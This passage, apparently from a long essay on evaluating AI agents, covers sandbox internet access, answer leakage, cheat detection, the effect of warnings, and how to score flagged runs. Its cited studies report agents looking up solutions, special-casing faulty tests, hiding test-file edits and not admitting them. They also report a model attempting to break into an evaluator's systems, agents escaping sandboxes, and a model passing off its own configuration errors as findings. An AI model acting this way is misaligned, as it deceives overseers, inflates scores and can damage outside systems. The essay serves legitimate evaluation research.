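In the other run, the same model was rebuilding a program called codesnap and downloaded pages about codesnap's programming interface from docs.rs, a public site that documents Rust packages. Four judges called this a violation, and five compared it to reading a manual. The codesnap run therefore didn't count as cheating, while the handlr run did, even though only the codesnap agent had looked up anything about the program it was rebuilding.

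More judges wouldn't have settled either case, because the rule was unclear. The current, more specific instructions ban downloading the project as a dependency and reading its cached source, which would seem to clear the handlr agent. But Yang and colleagues found that more capable models got around each specific prohibition by another route. Honest agents also had trouble interpreting the rules. While working on the video program FFmpeg, Sonnet 4.6 was unsure whether it could download a dependency that was in the same repository as FFmpeg's source code.

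Yang and colleagues blocked internet access in ProgramBench for simplicity and rigour. This does relatively little harm to the benchmark, because an agent can learn how the program behaves by running it. Blocking access would limit a test of literature research more. ProgramBench's instructions still list the prohibited actions, so that agents don't waste turns attempting them.

### Can judges agree and still be wrong?

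Judges can also agree with one another and be wrong. In the *BAITBENCH* study of planted shortcuts, Prasad and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 classify the same runs, and the two agreed on 93.6% of them (kappa 0.87). People then labelled 31 runs, mostly difficult ones. On the 25 with a clear verdict from everyone, each judge matched the human label 19 times (76%). On the 23 labelled runs where the two judges agreed, they matched the human label 18 times (78%).

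The sample was deliberately hard, so accuracy on ordinary runs is probably higher. But the judges probably misread some of the same runs in the same way, because their agreement was a much weaker sign that they were right than it should have been if their mistakes were independent.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports an even larger gap. Its AI judge was consistent with itself 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time. The judge was assessing task completion, not cheating, and the benchmark's scoring may contain errors too, but the gap still suggests that a judge can be very consistent without being accurate.

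Giving AI reviewers better information seems to help more than adding votes. CAISI found that its AI reviewers became much more reliable on hacking puzzles once they could compare the transcript with the intended solution. It also gave them examples of behaviour to flag and to ignore. CAISI treated disagreement between reviewers as a sign that the rule needed rewriting. Clearer instructions to the agents also reduced false flags.

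### Why audits of the same benchmark disagree

The amount of cheating that reviewers find also depends on what they count and how hard they look. Several groups, for example, have audited runs on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports that an audit called Meerkat found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%. CAISI's figure for the same benchmark was 0.3%.

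Much of this difference may arise because Meerkat's figure is a share of successful runs, while CAISI's is a share of all runs. If CAISI's agents had succeeded in 30% of runs, for example, its 0.3% would become 1% of successful runs. The two rates would match only if the agents had succeeded in about 9% of runs. The audits also covered different models, and Meerkat counted overwritten tests as well as solutions found online.

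Kouremetis and colleagues found far more cheating when they ran 22 models on 23 Cybench puzzles of medium difficulty, with web search available and no rule against using it to find solutions. In 78 of the 210 successful runs (37.1%), the agent had cheated or tried to. The only model that never tried to cheat solved no puzzles.

They noticed that a single AI judge often missed evidence in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and their average transcript had about 111. They therefore added a program that searched for telltale patterns, such as a web query naming the competition a puzzle came from. The judge reconsidered any run where it and the program disagreed, and a person settled any remaining disagreements.

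Kouremetis and colleagues also defined cheating more broadly, counting a web search as cheating if its wording showed that the agent was looking for the solution, even if the search found nothing useful. A "cheated pass" may therefore be a puzzle that the agent solved by itself after a fruitless search. They suggest that warnings in other evaluations had already suppressed some cheating, but this doesn't explain CAISI's low figure, because CAISI's old Cybench prompt had no rule against looking up solutions either. More likely explanations are that Kouremetis and colleagues tested newer models and gave them dedicated search tools, while CAISI's agents had to search through command-line tools.

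Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, set a stricter standard for counting a run as cheating. The records must show that the answer or a shortcut was available, that the agent used it, and that the grader gave credit for the result. If an agent reads a hidden file but submits work unaffected by it, the run doesn't count as cheating. This standard works better for correcting scores than counting attempts does.

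It is hard to show that an agent used what it found. In one case from Shao and colleagues, an agent had to design a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order. It submitted a published design with 60 comparisons, and the transcript contained no independent search for one. The researchers count this as use of an exposed answer, but the model may have remembered the design from its training, in which case it would have got the same score in a closed sandbox.

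Even a developer's own detector can miss cheating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists two corrections to published scores, made 17 days apart. An improved detector had found three more cases of cheating on Humanity's Last Exam and then further cases on BrowseComp. The scores changed by no more than about a quarter of a point, so the original review was good enough for most purposes.

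### What written rules achieve

Reviewers have less cheating to catch if rules prevent most of it. Kouremetis and colleagues tested whether rules can do this by running the same puzzles with two different warnings. The standard warning told agents to exploit the actual vulnerability and not to search for the solution. The severe one listed prohibited actions and threatened automatic failure.

Agents attempted to cheat on 33.0% of tasks with no warning, 18.6% with the standard warning and 8.5% with the severe one. The number of tasks with a prohibited web search fell from 161 to 25. Attempts to find the answer in the sandbox's own files and settings rose slightly, from 15 to 20, and seven models that hadn't tried this before did so under the severe warning. That warning named some of the files to avoid, so it may have prompted agents to look for answers there.

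The warnings also help to estimate how much cheating raised the pass rate. With no warning, agents passed 41.5% of tasks, but only 26.1% cleanly, meaning with no sign of cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap to cheating. That is probably too much, because clean passes rose to 36.0% with the standard warning and 34.4% with the severe one. Claude Opus 4.8 had 8 clean passes and 11 cheated ones with no warning. With the standard warning, it had 20 clean passes and no cheated ones, so it could evidently solve most of these puzzles without cheating.

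If the severe warning didn't improve performance in some other way, leakage added at most about 7 points to the average score. The figures for individual models are rough because each model attempted each puzzle only once per prompt. The researchers estimate that a difference of four puzzles could be due to chance.

Tests by UK AISI provide a partial check on these rates. Its hacking tasks have a defined scope and explicit rules, and an AI monitor looks for attempts to break them. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* calls the monitor's counts lower bounds. The news site The Decoder gives the rates for individual models, three of which Kouremetis and colleagues also tested:

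| Model | No warning | Standard warning | Severe warning | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.5% | 21.7% | 4.3% | 9.1% |

All three models attempted to cheat much less often in AISI's tests than on Cybench without a warning. The tasks and detectors differ, but the results fit the idea that explicit rules reduce cheating but don't end it.

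A rule can also change what the test measures. Phan and colleagues argue that a prompt listing every prohibited act turns the evaluation into a test of following instructions and signals to the agent that somebody may be checking. Agents may therefore take fewer shortcuts under such a prompt than they do in ordinary use. This matters less for an evaluator who only wants a score that cheating hasn't inflated.

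### From impossible coding tasks to internet lookups

The most carefully controlled evidence on warnings comes from tasks that no agent can solve honestly. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) used programming problems with one expected answer changed so that a correct program would fail the test. Any agent that passed had therefore cheated, and nobody had to judge its intentions. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated, it wrote code that treated the faulty test as a special case.

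With the normal prompt, Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 tasks. Ghosh then added a single sentence to the prompt:

| Content of the added sentence | Cheats in 60 tasks | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 | 64% |
| A person will review the work | 6 | 73% |
| The session is recorded | 6 | 73% |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 | 95% |

On 30 ordinary versions of the tasks, the model passed 29 with the normal prompt and 28 or 29 with each addition. This rules out a large loss of honest work, but not a small one. When Ghosh repeated the comparison for the notice about recording, the result was similar, with 24 cheats without the notice and 6 with it. The notice also didn't lead the model to cheat where it was told it wasn't being recorded. Ghosh gave it an extra command line, falsely described as unrecorded, and it cheated on 4 of 60 tasks but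 never used that command line to write the cheat.

These results only partly apply to internet lookups. The sandbox had no network, and rewriting code to satisfy a faulty test is grader gaming rather than leakage. "Do not special-case tests" is also a much clearer rule than "do not look up the solution", as the handlr and codesnap disputes show. Finally, an agent can pass an impossible task only by cheating, but an agent that looks up the answer to a solvable task might have been able to solve it anyway, so results from impossible tasks can't show how much cheating adds to a normal score.

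The timing of the cheating also differs. Half of the cheats in Ghosh's first large study came by the model's fourth turn, and 16 of 55 came before it had run any test. In the Cybench runs without a warning, the median first attempt to cheat came 42% of the way through. By then, an agent may have lost track of a warning given at the start, as apparently happened with the restriction on using OpenAI's models in PostTrainBench.

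There is also direct evidence that warnings reduce lookups. The severe warning reduced prohibited web searches on Cybench by 84%, which is within the range that Ghosh measured. But the effect on a particular model is hard to predict. Qwen3 Coder Next attempted to cheat on 17.4% of puzzles under each of the three prompts, and Phan and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when reminded to submit its own work.

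Ghosh's finding about honesty generalizes least well. The model described its special case in all 55 cheats when asked for a final report. AISI's models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. A special case is visible in the submitted code, so denying it would achieve little, but an agent that copies an answer from a website may leave no trace in its submission.

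Reviewers therefore need a record that the agent can't alter. In three of Ghosh's runs, the model changed a test file, ran the tests and restored the file, so only the log of its commands revealed the change. In another run, a network counter outside the agent's control recorded a connection attempt that the AI judge had missed. A proxy that logs every request can provide similar protection in an open sandbox, although the log won't show whether the agent used what it downloaded.

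Reviewing a run afterwards cannot undo harm the agent has already done. AISI once misconfigured a hacking task so that it was impossible to solve. The model tried to break into AISI's evaluation systems by running code on an outside internet service, which set off a security alert. AISI reports no damage, but says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. Evaluators who leave access open therefore need a way to stop a run in progress, even if they also penalize cheating afterwards.

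### How should a flagged run be scored?

Once reviewers have flagged a run for cheating, the evaluator has to decide how to count it. That choice can largely determine the result, as it did when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating runs counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

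METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Dropping the runs with cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so the 95% range was 13 to 11,400 hours. Much of the cheating used flaws in the test environment rather than the internet, but it creates the same scoring problem.

An invented example shows how each choice biases a score. Suppose an agent would solve 60 of 100 tasks if it used open access only as intended. Instead, it cheats on 30 of the harder tasks and passes them all, although it could have solved 12 honestly. It solves 48 of the other 70 without cheating, so its uncorrected score is 78. Reviewers flag exactly the 30 runs with cheating.

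Each way of scoring those runs amounts to giving them some average credit between 0 and 1. Let q be the share of tasks with a flagged run, h the share of those that the agent would have solved honestly, and c the credit they receive. Then

error in the score = q × (c − h)

Here q is 0.3 and h is 12/30, or 0.4. Dropping the flagged runs is equivalent to scoring them at the agent's success rate on the remaining tasks, 48/70, or 0.69. For the baseline option, suppose a flagged run receives 10% of a task's credit, as it might in a test that gives partial marks to an unimproved starting model. For the rerun, suppose the agent solves 9 of the 30 tasks in a closed sandbox, because 3 of the 12 it could have solved honestly require legitimate use of the internet.

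| Treatment of the 30 flagged runs | Credit | Score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the passes | 1 | 78 | +18 |
| Drop them | 0.69 | 68.6 | +8.6 |
| Rerun them closed | 0.3 | 57 | −3 |
| Give a baseline score | 0.1 | 51 | −9 |
| Count them as failures | 0 | 48 | −12 |

Failing the flagged runs or giving them a baseline score usually understates the agent's ability, as in the earlier examples, but dropping them can err in either direction. In this example the agent cheated on hard tasks, so dropping those runs left easier tasks and raised its score too high. Suppose instead that it cheated out of habit on 30 easy tasks, and that it could have solved 27 of them and 33 of the other 70. Without cheating, it would still score 60, but dropping the flagged runs would give 47, and counting them as failures would give 33.

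Dropping runs also means each agent's score comes from a different set of tasks. PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents replicate AI papers, still disqualifies flagged runs. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) explains that its judge searches the logs for forbidden web addresses and marks any runs that contain them for review first.

A rerun is usually the most accurate option because it measures what the agent can do without the leak instead of assuming it. It takes extra computing time, but only for the flagged tasks. Its main bias comes from removing legitimate access as well. An evaluator can reduce this bias by blocking only the source of the leak, as Anthropic did on BrowseComp after finding 11 unintended solutions by a team of Opus 4.6 agents. With the leaked pages blocked, the agents still answered 8 of the 11 questions correctly, and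 the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Losing three answers lowered the score by 0.24 points, so counting all 11 as failures would have lowered it by about 0.9 points.

If evaluators rerun a task with only the known leak blocked, the agent may find another copy of the answer, so reviewers would have to check the new transcript too. For its single-agent score on the same benchmark, Anthropic instead marked the three newly discovered cases as wrong, which was quicker and could have lowered the model's score by at most a quarter of a point.

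### What false flags cost an honest agent

All these calculations assume the flags are correct. In Ghosh's study the AI judge caught all 55 cheats, but it also flagged 5 of 202 honest passes, or 2.5%. In three of those five, the agent had adjusted its code to fit a faulty test in what was meant to be an ordinary task. In the other two, the agent tried to install NumPy, a standard mathematics library, which would be routine in an open sandbox.

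Even with this low error rate, many flags are false when cheating is rare. Suppose a judge with the same accuracy reviews 1,000 successful runs, and 3.4% involve cheating, as in the Meerkat audit. It would catch all 34 cheating runs and wrongly flag about 24 of the 966 honest ones, so about 41% of its flags would be false. If 37.1% of the runs involved cheating, as in the Cybench tests without a warning, only about 4% of the flags would be false. Human review of each flag is therefore most useful when cheating is rare, which is also when there are the fewest flags to review.

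How much a false flag lowers an agent's score depends on what the evaluator does with flagged runs. Suppose an honest agent solves 80 of 100 tasks and reviewers wrongly flag 8 of the successful runs. Its score falls to 72 if those runs count as failures and to 78.3 if the evaluator drops them. If the evaluator reruns them and the agent passes nine times out of ten, its expected score is 79.2. The score would fall further if the reruns had no internet access and the agent had needed it for some of those tasks.

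False flags probably also affect some agents more than others. An agent that reads the source code of its libraries and checks documentation will produce more transcripts like the handlr and codesnap runs than one that writes everything from memory. If disputed cases count as failures, the first agent can rank lower even though both are honest and equally capable.

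## Which setting should an evaluator choose, and what should a score report?

Whether an evaluator should close the sandbox depends on how the score will be used. A buyer choosing between coding models and a government office judging whether a model is dangerous may use the same benchmark, but they worry about different errors. CAISI therefore sets internet access according to the tasks, weighing how often agents use it legitimately, how often they misuse it, and how much each affects the results.

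### Comparing models on public tasks

A closed sandbox is usually the better choice for ranking models on tasks with published answers. An evaluator who only wants a ranking can accept lower scores, as long as they all fall by similar amounts. Leakage, however, affects models very unequally. On SWE-bench Pro, Cursor's restrictions lowered Composer 2.5's score by 20.7 points and Opus 4.6's by less than one, so the unrestricted scores partly reflected how readily each model looked up fixes. CAISI raises a similar concern that if some models exploit unclear rules more than others, the results measure that difference as well as ability.

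A closed sandbox can also favor some models over others. A model with more recent training data loses less when it can't open a library's documentation, because that data covers newer versions of the library. A model that usually searches before writing code may lose more. An evaluator can reduce these differences by including the documentation and common packages in the sandbox image.

Epoch AI and METR took this approach in MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rewrite existing programs without seeing the source code. The sandbox has no internet access, but an agent can run the original program with any input, read its documentation and study example tests. On average, 34% of the tests stay hidden, so an agent can't pass by storing the visible answers in a table. Grading happens in a separate sandbox without the original program. To check the design, the researchers told agents to cheat,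 and none succeeded with the current harness.

Isolation still narrows what a MirrorCode score measures. It stops agents from downloading third-party libraries, as Epoch AI intended, but a programmer rebuilding a compression tool would normally start from such libraries. The original programs are also open source, so a model may remember code it can't download. Models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on some they had apparently memorized, so memory is probably not the main reason they succeeded.

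### Estimating the most an agent could do

In a risk assessment, the evaluator wants to know what an agent could do for someone who gives it every advantage, including internet access. CAISI notes that for some tasks, full access may be the most realistic condition for measuring the "ceiling" of a model's capabilities.

An underestimate is also the costlier error here. If an evaluator wrongly reports a dangerous ability, the developer adds unnecessary safeguards or delays a release. If the evaluator misses a real one, the developer may release the model without those safeguards. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a missed danger, and p the probability that the model has the ability. Adding safeguards has the lower expected cost when

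p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (F + M)

If missing a danger is ten times as bad as a false alarm, safeguards are worthwhile whenever the probability that the model has the dangerous ability is above 1/11, or about 9%. To justify leaving them out, the evaluator needs strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. Failure in a closed sandbox is weak evidence of that, because the agent might have succeeded with one more package or web page.

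Leakage matters less when an agent's score in an open sandbox is low. Suppose a developer plans to add safeguards if an agent can solve 80 of 100 hacking tasks. An agent that solves 70 in an open sandbox falls short, apart from sampling error, even if it copied some answers. If it solved 85, the evaluator would have to find out how many of those successes came from leaks, because copying a published exploit is weak evidence that an agent can attack a new target.

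An open score can still fall below the agent's maximum. Angulo and colleagues warn that a model reported as unable to do something may have had too little computing power. They argue that without a stated budget, such a claim describes the limits of the harness rather than the model.

The research benchmark RE-Bench connects scores to risk by comparing agents with people. According to the *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, 61 machine-learning experts made 71 attempts at seven newly written tasks, under conditions equivalent to the agents'. If agents do significantly worse than experts with equivalent resources, they probably can't automate the experts' work. This reasoning would fail if only the experts could read documentation, because the sandbox might then explain the agents' lower scores. A company could also give agents more than equal resources, by running many copies on far more hardware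 than it would give one employee.

Open internet access is most dangerous in hacking tests because the agent may attack real systems, as happened in OpenAI's July incident. These are also the tests where a risk assessor most wants to know the upper limit of the agent's abilities. An evaluator can approximate open access with a well-stocked image, a registry proxy and frozen copies of web pages, but should then report that the agent might do better with the live internet.

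### Predicting usefulness in a research group

A research group deciding whether to use an agent should test it with the code, computers, documents and shared records that its own staff use. Even a fully open sandbox may lack most of these, since the group's training scripts and notes on failed experiments aren't on the internet.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeeded at tasks in the company's own research. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. That 54-point range is wider than most measured gaps between open and closed sandboxes. An evaluator who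 supplied the right tools could still get a misleading score by testing the wrong kind of work.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses this kind of company data to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks overestimate what agents can do in real research. Naam argues that evaluators favour clear-cut problems over messy ones because they need tasks that a program can grade. If so, a closed sandbox can overstate an agent's usefulness even though it withholds tools, and opening the sandbox wouldn't make the test any messier. But Naam compares one collection of tasks with another, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from messiness. The company figures also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's estimate for the shorter tasks doubled in seven months.

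### How CAISI set its access and rewrote its rules

CAISI runs its coding tests fully offline but allows package installation and access to approved sites in its hacking tests, where agents had more legitimate uses for the internet. It argues that some tasks can be solved entirely offline, and that for these the risk of cheating can far outweigh the value of internet access.

CAISI was sensible to take its coding tests offline early, even though it had found successes through leaked solutions in only 0.1% of its SWE-bench Verified logs. Cursor later found far more leakage with newer models on SWE-bench Pro. However, CAISI's offline coding scores are weaker evidence of the most a model can do.

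CAISI also rewrote its prompts, because some distinctions can't be enforced through network settings. It relaxed the CVE-Bench rule so that agents can read the target program's source code, and it tightened other rules. The Cybench prompt now bans looking up solutions. The CVE-Bench prompt now requires the agent to use the flaw described in the task, so an agent that knocks out the server by some other means fails.

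CAISI now aims to state every rule it intends to enforce and no others, in labelled blocks that contain no hints. It advises evaluators to check that agents comply, because a model could otherwise raise its score by ignoring the rules. The network settings should also match the prompt. If the prompt permits agents to download the target's source code but the allow-list omits the site that hosts it, an agent that follows the rules may fail for a reason unrelated to its ability.

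### Tasks whose answers are not online

An evaluator can leave internet access on with much less risk if nobody has published the solutions. Jain gives this as one reason Cursor prefers benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. Agents can then use their tools as they would in ordinary use. The evaluator still has to remove later git history, because it can reveal the fix in a private project as easily as in a public one.

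Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) has only ten tasks, such as calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system, and uses private code licensed from companies. Eight combinations of model and harness were each scored on eight runs per task, for 640 runs in total. The leader, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, solved 38.8%. If its 80 runs were independent, the margin of error would be about 11 points either way. But if the leader always passed some tasks and always failed the others, the runs would amount to only ten results, and the margin would be about 30 points.

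For research tasks, evaluators can measure how well a solution works instead of comparing it with a known answer. In AutoResearchExam, Bespoke Labs measures agents' progress over 24 hours on 29 machine-learning tasks. Agents try to improve a score on validation data, while a hidden test measures how quickly they find solutions that work on new data. An agent with internet access could find a good method online, but it would still have to make that method work on the task. The agents' rankings change with the length of time considered, so evaluators need to report both the time limit and the agents' internet access.

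An agent can't look up the answer to an unsolved scientific problem online. Inc. Russia describes a test in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open problems from specialists at US national laboratories. The systems had powerful computers, internet access and no time limit. None of their 135 papers met every condition set by the specialists. About 114 failed checks for scientific honesty, mostly because they described work that the system hadn't done.

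Isolation can't explain these failures, but the grading is questionable. GPT-6 Astra graded the papers and was also one of the systems tested. It produced 11 papers without violations, more than any other system. Human scientists agreed with its judgments of scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time.

Evaluators can also take tasks from their own organisation's work. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 such tasks, which included designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and got about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. These conditions suit a test of whether a model could take over an employee's work.

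Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the top-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria for human employees. They still count this as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of that work. At least one mistake was unrelated to access. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models.

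Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met Epoch's standard in November either, including the two that ranked highest on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A high rank on such an index therefore doesn't show that a model can do an organisation's work to the standard expected of its employees.

Private and newly made tasks take a lot of effort to use. Hong and colleagues found that evaluating models on Epoch's work took more effort than most standard benchmarks do. Long tasks also use a lot of computing power. MirrorCode's leaderboard allows each attempt seven days and 10 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so testing one model with three attempts at each of 30 tasks could use up to 900 billion tokens.

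Outsiders can't easily check private tests. Cursor sells Composer and runs CursorBench, so readers have to trust its choice of tasks and its grading. CAISI suggests that evaluators share transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and keep the rest private. For MirrorCode, Epoch AI published 22 of the 25 programs and kept three private. A much lower score on the private programs could suggest memorization, but three programs are too few to reveal a modest difference.

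Private tasks also become less private with use. Unless evaluators run the model on their own computers, each test sends material to the company that hosts the model. With open access, an agent could also post parts of a task online. Angulo and colleagues point out that a private test is compromised as soon as it is reachable online. They also argue that secrecy only prevents contamination in which the test itself enters the training data. Keeping a medical question private gives less protection if the question is based on a published case report, because the model may have read the report.

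Private test sets also change as models improve. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Averages from before and after such a change are calculated over different sets of tasks.

### What evaluators report about access

While reviewing its logs, CAISI found that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. It learned of the difference from transcripts the others had posted, because the benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify a preferred setting. Anyone comparing the published scores would have been comparing results from different test conditions. CAISI wants benchmark developers to state what access agents should have and which rules belong in the prompt.

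Angulo and colleagues argue that developers' instructions can't be enough. Whether an agent obtains an answer during a run depends on the model, the harness and what was available at the time, so the people who ran the test have to report it. They designed a form with four fields to accompany each published score:

| Field | What the evaluator reports |
|---|---|
| Strata | Scores for different groups of tasks, with the size of each group |
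| Elicitation budget | The harness and its version, the computing budget, the number of attempts and how they became one result |
| Contamination controls | The status of five routes by which answers can reach the model |
| Regeneration | Whether a published procedure lets others create fresh tasks |

Four of the five routes involve the model's training, and the fifth is leakage during the run. For each route, the evaluator enters "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". Angulo and colleagues accept "unknown" because outsiders can't inspect a closed model's training data. But the evaluator has the transcripts of the run, so "unknown" for leakage during the run usually means that nobody checked.

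An evaluator can mark leakage during the run as controlled only after dealing with answers inside the sandbox, answers on the web and the possibility of escape. Ruling out escape means monitoring the sandbox's boundary, because an agent that breaks out could alter its own transcript. In a sample record from Angulo and colleagues, the evaluator turned the network off and reviewed the transcripts but didn't monitor the boundary, so leakage during the run is "unknown" under the form's rules.

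Reporting the three risks separately would distinguish a carefully sealed coding test from one that nobody checked, whereas a single status puts both in the same category. The concern about escapes is reasonable, since OpenAI's own agents found some. Angulo and colleagues also don't count instructions to the agent as a control, because they only work if the agent obeys them. Evaluators should still report the wording of the instructions, since it greatly affected attempted cheating in the Cybench experiment with warnings.

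Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine 41 documents to find out what evaluators already report. The documents included developers' reports on new models, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations. They kept 38. In 21 of these, the model could have obtained answers from outside its own training during the run. Only eight of the 21 (38%) mentioned the controls against this, and only one (5%) described them fully. None of the 38 covered all five routes.

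The coders often disagreed about leakage during the run, giving the same code to 55% of the 29 documents used to measure agreement (kappa 0.24). When one coder recoded some documents, kappa across all the form's items was 0.84. Ten of the 18 remaining disagreements were about whether the question applied to the test. An author who had done none of the coding settled the disputed cases.

The 5% is therefore approximate, but full reporting would be rare under either reading. If the question had applied to all 38 documents and still only that one had answered it fully, the figure would be about 3%. But the audit may understate good practice, because the coders assessed only the first capability score in each document, even if the evaluator described a later test more fully.

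### An example record

The form doesn't have separate fields for scores under different access settings or for the share of runs that reviewers flagged. Cursor's test of Opus 4.8 Max can fill in a record that includes both. Using the figures from Jain, it would look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Ability tested | Solving real software tasks without retrieving the known solution |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.8 at Max effort |
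| Tasks | 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks |
| Access in the open setting | Public web and the project's git history |
| Access in the restricted setting | Package registries only, with earlier and later git history removed |
| Resources supplied | The project's code and a prepared image |
| Open score | 87.1% |
| Closed score | 73.0%, with package registries still available |
| Flagged share | 63% of successes in the open setting |
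| Review method | An AI auditor read the task and transcript without seeing the result |
| Auditor's accuracy | Unknown |
| Treatment of flagged runs | Counted as successes in the open score |
| Honest score with open access | 73.0% to 87.1%, if honest access does no harm and the restricted setting has no leaks |
| Runs per task in the restricted setting | Unknown |
| Time and computing limits | Unknown |
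| Boundary monitoring | Unknown |

Given this record, someone comparing models would use the 73.0% figure, while a risk assessor would start from the 87.1%. Not knowing the number of runs matters more than not knowing how accurate the auditor is, because the flags don't narrow the range of honest scores.
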